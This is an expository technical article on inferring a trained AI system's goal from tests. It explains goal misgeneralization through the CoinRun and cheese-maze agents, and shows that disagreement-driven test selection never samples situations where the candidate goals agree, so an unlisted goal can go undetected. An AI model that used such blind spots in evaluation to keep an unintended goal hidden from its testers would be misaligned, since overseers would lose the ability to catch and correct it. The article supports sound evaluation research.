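# Untested Situations Where Every Candidate Goal Predicts the Same Behavior

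## Inferring a trained system's goal from tests

Goal inference, or goal attribution, means working out what goal would account for a system's behavior. Psychologists do it when they watch a mouse in a maze, and marketers do it when they study what visitors to a website click on. In artificial intelligence, testers do it to predict what a trained system will do in situations where nobody has observed it yet. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the field has no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents, meaning systems that choose actions.

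Building a system does not automatically tell developers what its goal is, because most modern systems are made with deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a deep learning model learns from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Developers choose the data, a training objective and a procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model until it performs well. What the model learns is stored in those connection strengths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". It surveys the methods for reading the connection strengths directly and reports that these methods have lagged behind what the models can do. Testers therefore still rely heavily on behavior.

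A goal here is a description of what the system pursues, precise enough to predict what it does, and it implies nothing about an inner life. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that many goal attributions might yield identical predictions in the situations people care about, and that there may be no fact about which goal the system really has. If two descriptions predict the same behavior in every possible situation, it makes no practical difference which one a tester uses. The choice matters when they predict the same behavior in every situation tested so far but different behavior in an untested one.

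### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

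The agent still ran right competently, so its skills had survived the change, but its goal had gone wrong. It behaved as if it were pursuing "move right" and not "move to the coin". The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The reward had been correct throughout training, but every run to the right was also a run to the coin, so the reward could not favor one goal over the other.

Later work supports this result. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated it in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the moved coin in 59% of levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only be because training had taught the agent to avoid lava, monsters and dead ends. Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found signs in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that the agent's internal state does not represent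 the coin at all.

Including even a small share of training levels where the candidate goals predict different behavior can affect which goal an agent pursues. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often.

The moved coin counts against "move to the coin", but more than one explanation remains. Each level ends in a tall wall, so "move to the wall" predicts the same run as "move right" wherever the coin lies. Langosco and colleagues had reason to consider the wall, because the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to states beside it. They built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going. That settled the choice between these two goals in favor of "move right". The researchers could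 design this test only because they had already thought of the wall as a possible goal.

### Goals that training cannot separate

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the coin agent's predicament a formal definition, under the name *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let *S* be the set of conditions under which the developers can train (formally, probability distributions over the features of the environment). Let *U* be the goal that training rewards and *Ũ* some other goal. A policy is a rule that fixes how the agent acts on what it observes. The training environment is ambiguous between *U* and *Ũ* if, for every condition *σ* in *S*,

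OPT(*U*, *σ*) = OPT(*Ũ*, *σ*),

where OPT(*U*, *σ*) is the set of policies that serve *U* best under *σ*. In the coin game, with the coin always at the end, the best ways of reaching the coin are the best ways of reaching the end.

The equation has to hold only inside *S*. Outside *S*, the two goals may require different behavior. Friedl and colleagues call *Ũ* substantially divergent if, under some condition, every policy that is best for *Ũ* performs very badly according to *U*. They prove that if a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally on *S*, and the environment is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, the method may produce an agent that pursues *Ũ* under new conditions. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, which depends on which goals the training method tends to produce.

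Their own example is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer supplies the labels, all of which are right. The goals "give the correct verdict" and "give the verdict the engineer would give" fit this training equally well. They differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where the system would be most useful.

Training can produce the wrong goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training in which a small share *α* of the levels distinguishes the two goals. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most *α* on average. A training process that stops within *ε* of the best possible score can therefore end with the wrong goal whenever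 *α* ≤ *ε*.

Watching the agent for longer in the same place does not help either. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) splits the uncertainty that remains after an observation into two parts. For a given starting state,

H(*G* | *ξ*) = H(*G* | *Z*) + H(*Z* | *ξ*).

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, *G* is the goal, *ξ* is the observed course of action, and *Z* is the class of goals that produce the same behavior from that state. The last term is the uncertainty about which behavior the observer has just seen, which repeated runs can reduce. The term H(*G* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about which goal lies behind a behavior. Repeated runs don't reduce it, because the observer learns about the goal only from the behavior it produces, so a tester has to change the situation to reduce it.

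### Situations, candidates and regions

A *situation* is an environment, task or prompt in which testers could observe the system's behavior. A *candidate goal* is a goal that the testers have listed as a possible explanation of that behavior, precise enough to predict what the system does in each situation. The *candidate set* contains the candidates still under consideration. An *unlisted goal* is a goal that the system may have but that is not in the set, as "move to the wall" was before someone added it.

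The *agreement region* contains the situations in which all candidate goals predict the same behavior with the same probabilities. The *disagreement region* contains all other situations. The definition includes probabilities because real systems make mistakes. If one candidate predicts a left turn 95% of the time and another predicts it 60% of the time, they disagree, even though both make a left turn the likelier outcome. If the candidates are "move to the coin" and "move right", ordinary levels with the coin at the end belong to the agreement region, and levels with a displaced coin mostly belong to the disagreement region. Adding a candidate shrinks the agreement region or leaves it unchanged, and removing one enlarges it or leaves it unchanged.

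Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar but not identical division. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one, but the converse need not hold. Suppose the right goal permits two equally short routes and the wrong goal permits only one of them. The level is non-distinguishing, so training in it never penalizes the wrong goal. But it still lies in the disagreement region, because a tester who sees the agent take the other route has evidence against the wrong goal.

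### Testing where the candidates differ

Testers usually start with a list of candidate goals and find a situation in which the candidates predict different behavior. They run the system there, rule out the candidates whose predictions were wrong, and repeat until one is left. *Disagreement-driven selection* is any rule that picks the next test because the candidates' predictions differ there.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a version with guarantees. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behavior. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square *y* is too, but less so, and the agent passes through *y* only when *y* lies on a shortest path to *x*. The agent's behavior in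 the first grid fits both possibilities, so the experimenter moves the walls. In the new grid, *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, and the agent goes to *y*.

The method is attractive because it needs only a few well-chosen tests. Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will. The experimenter can pair off the states and offer the agent a choice within every pair at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state. Ten experiments are enough to find it among 1,024 states. A similar search finds the least rewarding state, and offering the agent gambles between these two states then reveals the values of the others. The total number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/*ε*, for *d* states and a permitted error of *ε*.

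They also tested a more limited experimenter, who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid. One square carried a reward of 10 and five squares a reward of 1. At each round, a greedy rule searched for the maze that would eliminate the most reward functions in the worst case. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square was about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two schemes that drew mazes at random. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after only 16 mazes. With a single maze, the error never fell below 5.

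Other methods assign probabilities to the candidates instead of eliminating them. They choose the test with the highest *expected information gain*, which is how much the test would reduce uncertainty, on average, about which candidate is true. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) describes this quantity as fundamental to Bayesian experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing experiments. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to learning an expert's goal, expressed as a reward function, by using it to choose the starting state from which to watch the expert next.

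Amin and Singh's guarantees depend on a candidate set that initially contains every possible assignment of rewards to the states within fixed bounds, so no reward function of that kind is missing at the start. Testers of real systems seldom have such a complete set. Arghal and colleagues add that the guarantees require an agent that observes everything, maximizes its reward perfectly and keeps the same goal in every new environment. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

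### An invented example with 1,000 mazes

This invented example uses the setting of a real maze-solving agent that Langosco and colleagues trained. Testers have a trained agent and 1,000 mazes, each with a piece of cheese in it. They list two candidate goals, "reach the cheese" and "reach the top-right corner". The candidates predict different paths in the 400 mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, and the same path in the 600 where it is in the corner.

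Under either candidate goal, the agent follows the predicted path 95% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that when it strays in one of the 400 mazes, it ends at the other candidate's target.

The agent's true goal, which is neither of the candidates, is "go to a door if there is one, otherwise to the corner". It pursues that goal with the same 95% reliability. Doors occur in 30 of the 600 mazes and in no others. The testers can see the doors, but no one has considered that they might matter.

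| Mazes | Number | "Reach the cheese" predicts | "Reach the top-right corner" predicts | The true goal leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese away from the corner, no door | 400 | the cheese | the corner | the corner |
| Cheese in the corner, no door | 570 | the corner | the corner | the corner |
| Cheese in the corner, with a door | 30 | the corner | the corner | the door |

Suppose the testers begin with even odds and run the agent in one of the 400 mazes, and it goes to the corner. The agent had a 95% chance of doing this if its goal was "reach the top-right corner" and a 5% chance if its goal was "reach the cheese", so the odds are now 19 to 1 for the corner. After three such runs, they are 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859 to 1. Testing only in the 400 mazes is more efficient in the ordinary sense than drawing mazes at random from all 1,000. Random draws would take seven or eight runs, on average,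 to include three from the 400, and the runs in the other 600 would leave the odds unchanged.

That tester is now very confident that the agent's goal is to reach the top-right corner. This conclusion correctly predicts the agent's usual path in 970 of the mazes but not in the 30 with doors, and the tester has not run the agent in any of those 30.

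## Why tests chosen by disagreement skip every situation where the candidates agree

Testers who choose each maze by its expected information gain will never pick any of the 600 mazes where the cheese is in the corner, including the 30 with doors. Both candidates predict the same behavior in those mazes, so the expected gain is exactly zero, whatever the agent has done so far. As long as neither candidate has been ruled out, every maze where their predictions differ has a positive expected gain and ranks higher.

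### The expected gain of a single test

To calculate the gain of a test, the testers need two things for each candidate goal *i*. One is its weight *w*ᵢ, the probability they currently give it. The other is the probability *p*ᵢ(*y*) that it predicts for each behavior *y* in that situation. The weighted average of the predictions, *m*(*y*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*y*), is the testers' overall forecast. The expected information gain is

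EIG = H(*m*) − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ H(*p*ᵢ),

where H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*) is the entropy in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

The formula measures uncertainty about behavior, although the testers want to reduce their uncertainty about the goal. This works because observing the behavior reduces uncertainty about the goal by as much, on average, as learning the goal would reduce uncertainty about the behavior. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used this symmetry in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* to simplify the calculation, so that testers don't have to work out how their weights would change after every possible result. The gain is high where the overall forecast is uncertain but each candidate's prediction is confident.

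A short rearrangement shows when the gain is zero. Because *m* is the average of the *p*ᵢ, its entropy H(*m*) equals −Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*) log₂ *m*(*y*), where the inner sum runs over behaviors. Putting this into the formula gives

EIG = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*) log₂ [*p*ᵢ(*y*) / *m*(*y*)].

The inner sum is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *p*ᵢ and *m*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The whole expression is therefore zero only if every candidate with a positive weight predicts *m*, so that they all predict the same probabilities. Conversely, if they all predict the same probabilities, each prediction equals *m* and every term is zero. The gain is therefore zero throughout the agreement region and nowhere else.

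In the maze example, the testers start with even odds. In one of the 400 mazes where the candidates differ, the overall forecast is half corner and half cheese, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each candidate's prediction is a 95–5 split, with an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. In one of the other 600 mazes, the overall forecast is the same 95–5 split that each candidate predicts, so the gain is 0. The table covers three runs that all end in the corner.

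| Runs so far | Odds for "reach the top-right corner" | Gain where the candidates differ | Gain where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.71 bits | 0 |
| 1 | 19 to 1 | 0.17 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 361 to 1 | 0.01 bits | 0 |
| 3 | 6,859 to 1 | 0.0006 bits | 0 |

If the testers decided in advance to stop once a candidate passed 99.9%, they stop after the third run, without having tested any of the 600 mazes where the candidates agree. If they continued, the fourth test and even the fortieth would still come from the 400 mazes where the candidates disagree, because a gain of 0.0006 bits is more than the zero bits they would gain from the other 600.

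### When the candidates agree that behavior is random

The gain can be zero even when the testers cannot predict what the agent will do. Suppose that in one of the 600 mazes two equally short routes lead to the corner, and both candidates predict that the agent takes each route half the time. The testers' forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each candidate's prediction, so the gain is again zero. The testers learn nothing about which candidate is right by watching the agent pick a route.

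At the start, this maze and a maze where the candidates differ both have a forecast entropy of 1 bit. Maximum entropy sampling, which picks the situation with the most uncertain forecast, therefore ranks them equally. This rule makes the same choices as expected information gain when every situation is equally noisy (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024, *Optimal experimental design*), but it chooses poorly when some situations are noisier than others. Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Maximum entropy sampling did poorly on it because it did not account for which points were merely noisy.

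Maximum entropy sampling does select situations where the candidates agree, but only the noisiest ones. The 30 mazes with doors have the same forecast as the ordinary mazes around them, so testers following the rule have no reason to choose them.

### Committee votes and the CAL algorithm

Several other selection rules come from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. Here, a label corresponds to the agent's observed behavior, and a classifier, a rule for assigning labels, to a candidate goal.

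Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, draws a sample of the classifiers that still fit the data. It counts each one's prediction as a vote and picks the example with the most evenly split vote. In the agreement region, all the candidates have the same most likely behavior, so the vote is unanimous and any situation with a split vote ranks higher. (If the candidates predict a tie between two behaviors, a committee that breaks ties at random can split by chance, which tells the testers nothing.)

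Counting votes also misses some disagreement. Two candidates that give a left turn probabilities of 95% and 60% both vote for left, although repeated runs could tell them apart. A later version of the method avoids this by comparing the full probabilities. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), that version computes expected information gain. The proof above therefore applies to it.

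The CAL algorithm, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, doesn't use probabilities. As Dasgupta describes it in *Two faces of active learning*, the algorithm receives examples one at a time and keeps every classifier that fits all the labels so far. If two of these classifiers disagree about the next example, it requests the label and drops every classifier that got it wrong. If they all agree, it records the label they predict without requesting the true one. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, calls this the very least one could expect of an active learning algorithm, since it never requests a label it can infer.

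The inference is sound if one of the starting classifiers is always correct. CAL never eliminates that classifier, so any label that all the remaining classifiers agree on must be correct. In the maze example, the true goal is not among the candidates. If the agent made no random mistakes, CAL would record "corner" for all 600 mazes without running the agent, and 30 of those entries would be false.

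### How the agreement region grows during testing

Dropping a candidate can remove disagreements but cannot add any, so the agreement region never shrinks during testing. When one candidate is left, the region contains every situation.

This growth can include situations that the testers would have examined at the start. Suppose the testers list a third candidate, "go to a door if there is one, otherwise to the cheese". This is still not the agent's true goal, which leads it to the corner when there is no door. But the new candidate predicts that the agent will run to the door in the 30 mazes with doors, so those mazes are now in the disagreement region.

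The testers give the three candidates equal weights and assume, as before, that a straying agent ends at the other predicted target. In the 400 mazes, "corner" disagrees with the other two candidates, which predict the cheese, and in the 30 mazes, the new candidate disagrees with the other two, which predict the corner. The gain is 0.65 bits in both kinds of maze. If the testers break the tie by drawing at random from the 430, they have a 93% chance of opening one of the 400.

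Suppose the testers run one of the 400 mazes and the agent goes to the corner. That result counts against both candidates that predicted the cheese, including the one that mentions doors. Another of the 400 mazes would now provide 0.29 bits of information and a maze with a door only 0.16 bits, so the testers stay with the 400. After three runs to the corner, they are more than 99.9% sure of "reach the top-right corner", and they stop without running any of the 30 mazes that could have tested the candidate that mentions doors.

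When testers assign probabilities to the candidates, the candidates lose weight gradually instead of being eliminated, but the effect is much the same. A test cannot provide more information about the goal than the testers still lack. In the original example with two candidates, the testers' remaining uncertainty after three runs is about 0.002 bits, so no maze can score higher than that by this measure.

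### When an unlisted goal stays hidden

An unlisted goal stays hidden if it predicts the same behavior, with the same probabilities, as some surviving candidate in every situation where the candidates disagree. Every test result in those situations is then equally likely under both goals. The testers become more confident in the candidate, just as they would if it were the true goal, and more tests of the same kind won't correct them.

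If an unlisted goal differs from every surviving candidate somewhere in the disagreement region, testers can detect it by running the agent often enough in the situations where it differs. They will then see behavior that no candidate explains. An unlisted goal therefore escapes testers who examine the whole region thoroughly if and only if it matches a surviving candidate throughout that region. If testers stop early, the goal only has to match a candidate in the situations they tested. In the maze example, a goal could escape notice by matching "reach the top-right corner" in the three mazes they opened.

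Goals that meet the condition are easy to construct by changing any candidate's predictions only in the agreement region. If the agent had two options in each of the 600 mazes, it could behave in 2⁶⁰⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, and all but one would differ from what the candidates predict. Nearly all of these are arbitrary patterns that training is unlikely to produce. The plausible ones follow a simple rule about a feature of the environment, such as a door, that does not occur in the disagreement region.

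Skipping the situations where the candidates agree therefore does less harm when the features of those situations also appear where the candidates disagree. Suppose that 30 of the 400 mazes where the candidates differ also had doors. An agent that went to the door in one of those 30 would end up where neither candidate predicted, and an attentive tester would notice. But a tester who tried only three of the 400 mazes, chosen at random, would have a 21% chance of including one with a door.

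Updating the odds between candidates does not show whether all of them are wrong, so testers also have to compare each result with what the leading candidate predicted. Suppose both candidates give a 1% chance that the agent ends up somewhere unexpected, and it runs to the door. That result is equally unlikely under both, so the odds between them do not change. The candidates' probabilities always add up to 1, even when every candidate predicts badly. Huan and colleagues note that choosing experiments to tell models apart assumes that the true model is among those being considered.

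### Uncertainty about how reliable the agent is

So far, the testers have known that the agent follows its goal 95% of the time. In practice they would have to estimate this rate. Statisticians call a quantity like this a nuisance parameter, because it affects the results but is not what the experimenter wants to learn. When the testers don't know the rate, mazes where the candidates agree can have some value.

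*Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) splits a test's total expected information gain into the gain about the target, here the agent's goal, and the gain about the nuisance parameters, here the agent's reliability, once the target is known. Suppose the agent's reliability is either 95% or 60%, with equal probability whatever its goal. A maze where the candidate goals predict different behavior then gives an expected 0.23 bits about the goal and 0.14 bits about reliability. A maze where they predict the same behavior also gives 0.14 bits about reliability, but none about the goal.

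A rule that adds up both kinds of gain still ranks mazes where the candidates differ above mazes where they agree. As the testers become sure of the goal, the first kind of gain shrinks towards zero and the two kinds of maze become almost equally valuable, but a maze where the candidates agree never ranks higher.

Testers who wanted to measure only reliability would choose situations where the candidate goals agree. Suppose they don't know whether an agent wants to reach the cheese or the corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere and a single run ends in the corner, they can't tell whether the agent succeeded or failed, so they learn nothing about its reliability. If the cheese is in the corner, both goals have the same target, so the testers can count how often the agent misses it.

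The measurement matters because a wrong value can mislead the testers about the goal. Sloman and colleagues call this negative interference and prove that under some conditions its severity has no limit. Suppose the agent's goal is the cheese and it pursues that goal only 60% of the time, but the testers assume 95%. Three runs have a 6.4% chance of all ending in the corner, which would lead the testers to give odds of 6,859 to 1 for the wrong goal. If they had used 60%, the same results would give odds of only about 3.4 to 1. A few runs in mazes where the candidates agree would have exposed the mistake, since the agent would have missed the corner in about two runs out of five.

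The testers might also come across a door by chance during such runs. But measuring reliability doesn't require varied mazes, so they could use the same convenient one each time. If they did find a door, they might record the run as another of the agent's ordinary mistakes.

### A robust version of information gain

Statisticians have long known that expected information gain can mislead when the model behind it is wrong, and they have proposed more cautious versions. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of experiments as a game against an imaginary opponent. The experimenter chooses a policy for selecting tests, and the opponent then alters the probabilities in the experimenter's model, within a fixed limit, to make those tests as uninformative as possible. The best policy is the one that still yields the most information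 after these changes.

The solution replaces the ordinary gain with

I_α = min over *ν* of D_α( *p*(*g*, *y*) ‖ *p*(*g*) *ν*(*y*) ).

Here *p*(*g*, *y*) is the model's joint probability of goal *g* and behavior *y*, *ν* is any probability distribution over behaviors, and D_α is the Rényi divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number *α* lies between 0 and 1 and represents how much the experimenter trusts the model. As *α* approaches 1, the formula approaches the ordinary gain. Lower values give more cautious results, and as *α* approaches 0, the gain of every test goes to zero.

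The robust gain is still zero in the agreement region. The behavior there doesn't depend on which candidate is true, so *p*(*g*, *y*) = *p*(*g*)*m*(*y*), and choosing *ν* = *m* makes the two sides of the divergence identical. With *α* = 0.5, the gain from the first test falls from 0.71 to 0.48 bits in a maze where the candidates differ and stays at 0 in a maze where they agree.

The robust method makes the testers slower to commit. It raises each result's probability to the power *α* before updating the weights, so with *α* = 0.5, three runs to the corner give odds of about 83 to 1 instead of 6,859 to 1. The testers would need five such runs to pass 99.9%, and all five would come from the same 400 mazes.

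The method was built to guard against tests that look more informative than they are, and it does that well. When Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated a comparison of two product variants whose results varied more than the model assumed, choosing *α* = 0.115 cut the typical error of the estimates from 0.106 to 0.071. A maze with a door presents the opposite problem, because it looks worthless but would be very informative. Abdulsamad and colleagues remark that their opponent concentrates on the informative experiments and ignores the uninformative ones.

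Using a different measure of information will not lead testers to situations where the candidates agree. Huan and colleagues report that Ginebra proposed a minimal set of requirements in 2007 for any valid measure of the information in an experiment, including that the measure must be zero when the result does not depend on the unknown quantity. If the unknown quantity is which of the listed candidates is true, every such measure gives zero value to tests where all the candidates predict the same behavior. To cover these situations, testers have to change the list, for instance by adding a catch-all hypothesis, or choose some tests by a rule that does not depend on the candidates.

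### The case for leaving the agreement region untested

There is a good argument that skipping the situations where the candidates agree does not matter if the testers only want to know which listed candidate fits the agent best. Every candidate makes the same prediction in those situations, so a wrong prediction counts equally against all of them and cannot change the answer.

The maze example shows this. Ignoring the agent's random mistakes, "reach the top-right corner" is wrong in the 30 mazes with doors, or 3% of the total. "Reach the cheese" is wrong in those 30 and in the 400 where the cheese is elsewhere, or 43%. The 40-percentage-point difference comes entirely from those 400 mazes.

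Dasgupta makes this argument in general form when describing DHM, an extension of CAL by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni. DHM is meant for cases where no classifier on the list is perfect. It keeps every classifier whose measured error is close to the lowest, requests a label where the remaining classifiers disagree, and records their shared prediction as the label everywhere else. Some of these recorded labels may be false, but because all the remaining classifiers agree with them, each false label shifts their measured errors by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. In the mazes, DHM would measure errors of 0% and 40% instead of 3% and 43%, and "corner" would still have the lower error.

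The argument is stronger if the true goal is on the list. Where all the candidates agree, they then share the true goal's correct predictions, so tests there would only confirm what the testers already know.

But testers usually also want to know whether the best candidate predicts the agent well enough to rely on, and they can't learn that from the ranking. Suppose all 600 mazes had doors. "Corner" would then be wrong in 60% of all mazes and "cheese" in 100%. The difference would still be 40 points, and every test in the 400 mazes would come out as before. Those tests therefore can't show whether "corner" is wrong in 3% of all mazes or in 60%.

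Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, prove theorems that separate these two kinds of knowledge. Their algorithm requests the label of each example with some probability *p* and gives each labeled example a weight of 1/*p*, to make up for similar examples that it skipped. Suppose *p* never falls below some positive minimum *p*min. Then, after *T* examples and with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the estimated error of every one of *N* classifiers lies within

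(√2 / *p*min) · √[(ln *N* + ln(2/*δ*)) / *T*]

of its true error. The bound widens as *p*min falls, and at zero there is no bound at all.

Another version sets *p* to the largest difference between the surviving classifiers' possible losses on an example, where a loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction. This version never requests a label where the survivors agree. Its theorem is weaker because it covers only the differences between the classifiers' errors. Those differences are enough to find the best classifier on the list, but not to show how good it is.

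A positive minimum probability must also be large enough to make a test likely. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) presents a related algorithm whose probability of requesting a label never reaches zero. The guaranteed minimum at step *n* is 1/*nⁿ*, which is one in ten billion by the tenth step. The paper calls this bound very crude, and the actual probabilities may be much higher, but a tester could not rely on the guarantee to get a maze with a door tested.

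Research on evaluating trained models supports the same distinction. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) studied how to choose test examples for measuring a fixed model's error rather than improving the model. Choosing examples by information gain worked worse than choosing those on which the model's own prediction was most uncertain. Information gain discounts uncertainty that more data cannot reduce, but errors from that source still count in a model's score. Kossen and colleagues also gave every example a minimum chance of selection. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats evaluation as estimating an average error over a stated population of inputs, and corrects for selecting them unevenly.

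Testers may need extra tests to confirm their answer even when their list contains the true goal. Hanneke (2011) points out in *Activized Learning* that an algorithm can need far fewer labels to find a good classifier than to verify it. In the mazes, three runs were enough to pick the better of two candidates, but they give no bound on how often that candidate is wrong in the other 600.

### Candidates dropped too early and candidates never listed

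Dasgupta gives an example that looks much like the problem with the doors but has a different cause. The data lie on a line in four groups, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the points from left to right. The first group is negative, the second is positive, the third is half negative and half positive, and the fourth is positive. Each classifier on the list is a threshold that labels every point to its left negative and every point to its right positive.

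A simple learner starts with a few random labels, which will probably all come from the two large groups. It fits a single threshold near the middle of the line, inside the third group, and then requests the label of the point closest to that threshold. Every later request also comes from the third group. The learner ends with a threshold that mislabels the whole second group, giving an error of 5%. A threshold between the first and second groups would have an error of 2.5%, but the learner never finds it, even with unlimited labels, because it never requests a label from the second group.

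The better threshold was on the list from the start, but the learner missed it because it fixed on one classifier too soon and used that one to judge every later example. DHM avoids this by keeping every threshold between the two large groups. Those thresholds disagree about the second group, so DHM requests labels there.

This remedy would not have led testers to the doors, because "reach the cheese" and "reach the top-right corner" would still agree in all 30 mazes no matter how long the testers kept both. To tell the two problems apart, testers can restore every candidate that was ever on the list and check whether any two disagree about the neglected situation. Some disagree about the second group of points, but none disagree about the doors in the original example, so someone has to think of a new candidate or run the agent there without one.

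On the same line of points, even the better threshold mislabels 2.5% of the points, because no single threshold fits all four groups. Keeping the whole list cannot produce the correct labeling, which was never on it. DHM is guaranteed only to come close to the best classifier on the list.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to infer the reward function a person has in mind by asking which of two robot movements the person prefers. The method asks only about pairs on which the remaining reward functions disagree, and it discards the functions that conflict with the answers. In the basic version, one mistaken answer permanently removes the true reward function. A more cautious version allows for a set share of false answers in each batch, which keeps it from discarding a reward function too early. The proof that the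 true function survives still assumes that it was in the starting set.

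## Experiments comparing disagreement-driven tests with random ones

Several research groups have simulated experimenters who choose their tests in different ways and compared how well they do. Most of these studies measured how accurate the experimenters' final theories were. None looked for a goal in a trained system that was missing from the list of candidates, so they bear on that problem only indirectly.

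Choosing experiments by disagreement works as expected when the true model is among the candidates. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) compared it with random choice on eight candidate models of cause and effect among four variables. The results contained no noise, and the true model was always one of the eight. Experiments chosen by disagreement identified it in 1.5 rounds on average, compared with 2.24 for random experiments. Random choice does much better in some studies where none of the available theories is quite right.

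### Simulated scientists who choose their own experiments

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists and found that those who chose experiments at random developed the most accurate theories. The journal *Collective Intelligence* published the study in February 2026, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026). The figures below come from the earlier preprint.

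Each group of five or ten simulated scientists studies an artificial world, which can be pictured as an alien species whose members differ in height, weight, brain size, memory and other properties. Each world has 20 or 100 such properties, and its inhabitants fall into 2, 10 or 30 clusters. To run an experiment, a scientist fixes the value of one property, such as height, and then measures other properties of an individual with that value.

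A scientist's theory is an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses each observation into three or six numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. The theory's error is the difference between the reconstruction and the original. Because the world has 20 or 100 properties, the theory can only approximate it. The scientists retrain their theories as new data arrive and share data or theories with each other until the group has made 300 observations.

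Dubova and colleagues compared seven strategies in about 9,060 simulations. They used a regression to separate the effect of the strategy from the effects of group size, the complexity of the world and other settings. The table shows each strategy's error relative to random choice, in the model's units. A negative number means a smaller error.

| Strategy | Where the scientist looks next | Error on the group's own data | Error on the whole world |
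|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | near an observation that the theory explains well | −433 | +1,228 |
| Falsification | near an observation that the theory explains badly | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement | near an observation on which two scientists' theories differ | −405 | +667 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | near an observation that meets both conditions | −431 | +720 |
| Disagreement and falsification | near an observation that meets both conditions | −282 | +582 |
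| Novelty | far from all earlier observations | +158 | +262 |
| Random | anywhere | 0 | 0 |

The scientists who followed disagreements explained their own data much better than those who chose at random, with error lower by about 405 (95% confidence interval 364 to 445). But when Dubova and colleagues tested the same theories on 10,000 fresh samples from the whole world, the disagreement group's error was higher by about 667 (interval 554 to 780). All five strategies that relied on theories showed this reversal. The scientists who used them collected less varied data, and the variety shrank further as they learned. Narrow data are easier to explain, so the theories looked successful to the scientists who held them.

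Across all the simulations, groups that explained their own data better than average also tended to explain the world better than average, so overfitting alone does not explain this result. How well a group explained its own data was a reasonable guide to how well it explained the world when comparing groups that used the same strategy, but it was misleading when their strategies differed. The tester in the maze example faces a similar problem, because the three runs that match "reach the top-right corner" provide no information about the 600 mazes where the candidates agree.

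Scientists who followed the losing strategies made their first ten observations at random and 10% of their later choices at random, but this was not enough to close the gap. Seeking variety for its own sake did not close it either. The novelty seekers collected the most varied data, but many of their observations were of unusual individuals who revealed little about the rest of the population.

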